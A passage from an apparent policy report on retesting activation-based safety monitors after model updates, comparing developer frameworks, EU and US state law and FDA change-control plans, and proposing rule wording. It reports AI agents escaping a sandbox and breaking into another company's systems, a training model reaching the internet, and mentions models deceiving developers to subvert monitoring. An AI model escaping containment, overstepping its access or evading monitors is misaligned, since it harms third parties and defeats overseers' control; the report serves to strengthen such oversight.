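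An assessor could hold a separate canary set, run the monitor on it at each major release, and report only the detection rates. The developer then couldn't train on the prompts or choose ones that suit its monitor. This would be simplest for a probe that reads prompts, because the assessor wouldn't have to label any replies.

### Attacks that nobody has tried

A confidence bound accounts only for random variation in the choice of test prompts. If the canaries come from known kinds of attack, a lower bound of 71% does not apply to new kinds, which the monitor could miss even if it passes every test in the fragment.

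This objection is correct, and it limits what a developer can conclude when a monitor passes. But if the monitor no longer catches attacks that its approval depended on, the developer still has a good reason to hold the release, whatever other attacks exist.

OpenAI's account of its monitoring includes both kinds of evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed, through its expanded monitoring, the July attack in which its own agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI already knew about this attack when it built the expanded system. In September, a model in training reached the internet in a different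 way, and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. This single incident is better evidence about unknown behaviour, but activation probes are only the first layer of the system.

Clymer and colleagues deal with unknown attacks by limiting how long an attack can go uncorrected. The developer in their example keeps searching for weaknesses after release and promises to fix them, or restrict access, within a month. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because a novice needs a long time to carry out an attack.

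A developer could use the same simulation to decide how urgent re-validation is. If the risk would take three months to build up, retesting a minor update in the first few days after release might be tolerable, provided the developer is ready to restore the old version. Clymer and colleagues note that a month is too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days. If a monitor guards against such an attack, the developer has to finish retesting it before releasing the new model to outside users.

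## What developers' frameworks and laws require when a model changes

In the invented safety case, any change to the model's weights voided the monitor's test results. Published frameworks and laws instead mostly call for new work when a model becomes more capable or when its developer judges that a change matters.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists evaluation timelines among the features these policies share. Evaluations may happen during training and before and after deployment. Such timelines are a good way to catch new capabilities, but a monitor can fail after an update that adds no capabilities, such as a short round of safety training.

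### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main product is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the risks of all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. A report appears every three to six months and, unlike a system card, "will not be published with each new model release".

Anthropic must produce a separate analysis sooner if it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model's risks of sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models, it has 30 days from that conclusion to produce the analysis. A quantised copy or another round of safety training would rarely meet either condition.

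The schedule can leave a new model out of Risk Reports for months. Each report covers the models in service on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Suppose one report has a coverage date of 1 March and appears on 31 March, and the next appears on 30 September. A model released on 2 March could go nearly seven months before a Risk Report covers it. If Anthropic withdrew the model in July, it would be in service on neither coverage date and might never appear in a report.

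In the report, Anthropic describes its mitigations for each covered model "along with discussion of their effectiveness". It expects to analyse similar models together and must justify the grouping. Grouping is reasonable for a text classifier that reads only prompts, but a frozen probe can have very different alarm rates on two similar models.

Anthropic also plans to keep "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". A probe that lost half its detections might well fall below that standard. The policy has no clause on retesting classifiers after a model update, though retesting is how Anthropic would detect such a loss.

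In another clause, which covers changes to safeguards, Anthropic commits to keep its practices in line with the last report or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". A frozen monitor could easily fall outside this clause because nobody has changed it. If the report described a probe that screens all traffic, that description would still be accurate after the update, even if the probe now missed most attacks.

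Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. A report must have outside review only if it has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the safeguards work.

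Earlier versions had a more mechanical trigger. Version 2.0, from October 2024, required Anthropic to repeat its capability assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The second condition at least counted small updates together. The interval was previously three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

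Anthropic (2026) keeps its non-binding safeguard plans from 2024 in its log of changes to the policy. The plans include "rapid retraining, validation, and testing of classifiers" in response to newly discovered attacks. A new model is an equally good reason to test a classifier that reads activations.

### OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have "robust and effective safeguards" before deployment, and one that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

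The framework applies to a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. A Safeguards Report sets out the evidence that safeguards are sufficient. The framework covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers significant changes in how people can use a model, if those changes make the old report inapplicable.

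An old Safeguards Report can therefore cover a new model version. This reuse makes sense for account bans but not for activation classifiers, which OpenAI in practice trains and tunes separately for each model.

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI wrote in August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring its training and deployment safeguards together. On 1 September, it was still using the framework's existing threshold to classify Astra as Critical. Later that month, it said in its guidelines for training runs that it was working on a separate framework to codify them. OpenAI seems not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December.

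The stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI described in November cover safeguards as well as models. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, but this is not guaranteed. Before deployment, OpenAI also evaluates each model's monitorability, which it defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour "from a model's reasoning and actions". A model could do well on this evaluation even if its activation classifier has the wrong threshold.

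OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy both California's law and the EU's code of practice. In it, OpenAI commits to assess how effective its safeguards are and to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The record includes "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". An update to a model whose activations a monitor reads would be an obvious condition to list, and OpenAI could add it without changing the framework.

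According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise its model reports if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. At least every six months, it also considers whether the reports for its most capable models need updating.

Outside checks are growing. The assessors that OpenAI appointed in November can get access to model checkpoints and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is a good place to look for an outdated classifier because the weights change throughout the run. But none of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, involves testing misuse monitors after an update to a released model.

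### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, is organised around capability levels. The company's *Frontier safety* page describes protocols for detecting "throughout the model lifecycle" when a model reaches such a level, and plans for reducing severe risks when it does. In 2025, the company said it would reassess a later version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

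This kind of trigger has the same weakness as Anthropic's. The weakness matters because Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini, and a small update could disturb them without making Gemini more capable.

Google DeepMind's framework involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". The frontierrisk newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement overall, but calls its new governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. An outsider would therefore struggle to find out whether anyone had retested a probe.

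### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes the duties in more detail, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

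Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and when that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the explanation has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include post-training or new tools that materially change what the model can do. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment and the updated report before putting the changed model on the market.

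This is the most detailed rule on model changes in any of these texts, and it also covers safeguards. Developers have to assess whether their mitigations work as planned and whether someone could get around them. The code's examples of mitigations include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, but not monitors that read activations.

The duty to update applies only once a company has grounds to believe that something is wrong. With a frozen monitor, those grounds usually come from running the tests, so a company that didn't retest would have no evidence of a problem and could conclude in good faith that it didn't need to update its report. The code also requires lighter evaluations at trigger points that the developer chooses, such as a stage of development. A developer could largely avoid this problem by making every change of weights a trigger point and including its monitors in the evaluation.

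A developer can do less work, for example by skipping independent outside evaluators, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no known differences, including in safety mitigations, that would foreseeably increase the risk. A 4-bit copy would usually meet the benchmark condition, because quantisation rarely makes a model more capable. Whether it met the second condition could depend on whether anyone had tested its monitor.

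The AI Office gets the full model report, while the public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

These rules mostly don't apply to companies that adapt someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few customers' adapters would come close to that threshold, but even a small adapter can disturb a monitor.

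### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a version qualifies.

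The framework must also describe how the developer reviews, before deployment, whether its mitigations are adequate, and how it uses third parties to assess how well they work. The law therefore covers safeguards, but the developer decides how to test them. The transparency report for each model summarises the risk assessments and how outside evaluators were involved, but it need not give a monitor's detection rate.

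The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers must report such incidents. A monitor that stops working because an update changed the model's activations would not by itself qualify.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can ask a court to impose a penalty of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that, in the attorney general's words, showed a "loss of control". ITPro doesn't name the law behind the suit, so it's unclear whether the case will test SB 53.

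New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it leaves much the same gap. Unlike California's law, it creates a dedicated office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. These could be a useful check on re-validation if the developer has kept its test results for every version. But a model can go through many updates in a year, so an auditor may not discover a broken monitor until long after the company has replaced both it and the model. Audits are also easier when the developer has made a specific promise, such as testing the monitor before each release, than when it has promised only that its mitigations will be adequate.

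### Three updates under the same rules

The table compares how the rules apply to a 4-bit copy of a released model, a further round of safety training and a much more capable successor. It assumes that the first two add no capabilities and that the developer makes all three publicly available.

| Text | 4-bit copy | More safety training | Much more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Next Risk Report, perhaps grouped with the original | The same | Separate risk analysis |
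| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Usually nothing new if the old Safeguards Report still applies | The same | New capability tests, and safeguards if it reaches a threshold |
| EU code | An update if the old justification no longer holds | The same | Full assessment and model report before release |
| California's SB 53 | A transparency report if the developer considers the copy substantially modified | The same | Transparency report |

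All four texts require something for the third update, after which the old probe may not run. The probe still runs after the first two updates, but no text clearly requires anyone to check its scores before release.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices that use AI. The maker of an authorised device normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the maker can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. As long as it follows the plan, it can then make the listed changes without seeking a new authorisation each time.

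The FDA's final guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. A company might sell software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans and expect to retrain it for a new make of scanner.

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change in enough detail to test it. Here, the company would name the type of scanner and the part of the software it will retrain.
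2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria, such as detecting at least 90% of strokes on scans that the company didn't use for training. If the new version fails, the company doesn't release it.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, compared with the unmodified device.

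A plan for an internal monitor could have the same parts. The description would list changes to the model, such as a 4-bit copy or another round of safety training. The protocol would specify the benign reference set, the canary set and the pass thresholds. The impact assessment would consider the effect of making both changes together.

That last part can catch a problem that separate tests miss. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of benign prompts and its limit is 1.5%. Safety training multiplies the rate by 1.4 and quantisation by 1.3, so each update passes alone. If the effects compound, a 4-bit copy of the retrained model would flag about 1.8% and fail.

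### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison works well for routine updates. A developer usually knows months ahead that it will compress a model or give it more safety training, so it can write the tests before it has any results to defend. Under the plan, an update that passes can also go out without a new review, which developers who release often would value.

The comparison with medical devices is weaker for major releases, because a general-purpose model has no narrow intended use. The FDA expects planned changes to a stroke detector to stay within its intended use, but a new general-purpose model may write better exploits, accept far longer inputs or control new tools, and nobody can list all the consequences in advance. For a major release, the sensible equivalent of a new FDA submission is a full test of the complete safeguard.

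The two fields also differ in what changes. A medical device maker plans changes to the software it will test, while a company with a frozen monitor changes the model the monitor reads. The company's plan therefore has to list changes to the model, because a plan that covered only changes to the monitor would never apply.

Unlike a device that reads brain scans, a monitor also faces people who look for whatever it misses, such as those who want help with a cyberattack. A device that passes on a representative set of scans will probably do about as well on next month's patients, but a monitor's test results don't give the same assurance against new attacks. Like the safety case, the plan would therefore need events that trigger a review.

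The largest difference is that the FDA reviews the plan and can refuse to authorise it. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers publish frameworks but don't need anyone to approve them. The EU's AI Office receives model reports and can demand changes, but developers don't need its permission to release a model. Without a reviewer, a company could write a plan with acceptance criteria that are very easy to meet.

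The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. If such a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. Lawmakers could extend this approach to general-purpose models and their monitors.

### Wording that would close the gap

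The closest published proposal came from OpenAI around the start of December. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set capability limit. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on how well the company can monitor its models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

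This would make safeguards a condition of progress, which most current texts do not. But the trigger would still be capability, which OpenAI favours measuring mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also a poor warning sign for monitors, since Duan's quantisation tests showed that it can improve while many sparse autoencoder features change.

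A rule for internal monitors needs a different trigger, namely any change that can alter the activations they read. The following clause is an illustration:

> Before deploying a changed version of a model, the developer will test every activation-based monitor that its risk assessment relies on. It will measure the false-positive rate and the detection rate in each harm category on the changed version, and compare them with limits set before the test. It will not deploy the version until each monitor, or a tested replacement, meets those limits. A changed version is one with different weights, adapters, numerical precision, tokeniser, chat template or default system text.

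Smaller additions would fit the existing texts. These are illustrations too.

| Text | Possible addition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, on the contents of Risk Reports | "For each classifier that reads activations, we will state the model version on which we last tested it and whether it met its limits." |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, on its scope | "A Safeguards Report does not cover a new version until we have retested the safeguards that read the model's activations." |
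| Google DeepMind's framework, on reassessment | "We will retest activation probes after any change to the model, whether or not its capabilities have increased." |
| EU code, on updates to model reports | "A change to the model counts as grounds for an update until the developer has retested the mitigations that depend on its activations." |
| A developer's framework under SB 53 | "We treat a version as substantially modified if a monitor we rely on fails its limits on that version before repair." |

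Under the EU addition, the developer would have to test the monitor to avoid updating the report, whereas now it may have to update the report only if it happens to have tested the monitor.

Anthropic has an argument against rules like these: it stopped listing the controls that future models will need because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about risk. A rule that required a linear probe at a particular layer would deserve that criticism, but the clause above lets the developer design the monitor and set the limits. A company that uses only text classifiers on prompts would have nothing to retest under this clause.

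Publishing exact detection rates for each harm category could help attackers choose which category to target first. A developer could publish only the model version, the date and whether the monitor passed, and give the detection rates to an outside assessor or regulator.

The clause for SB 53 needs no new legislation, because the law already requires large developers to explain when they consider a model substantially modified and to follow what they publish. California could penalise a company that adopted the clause and then ignored it.
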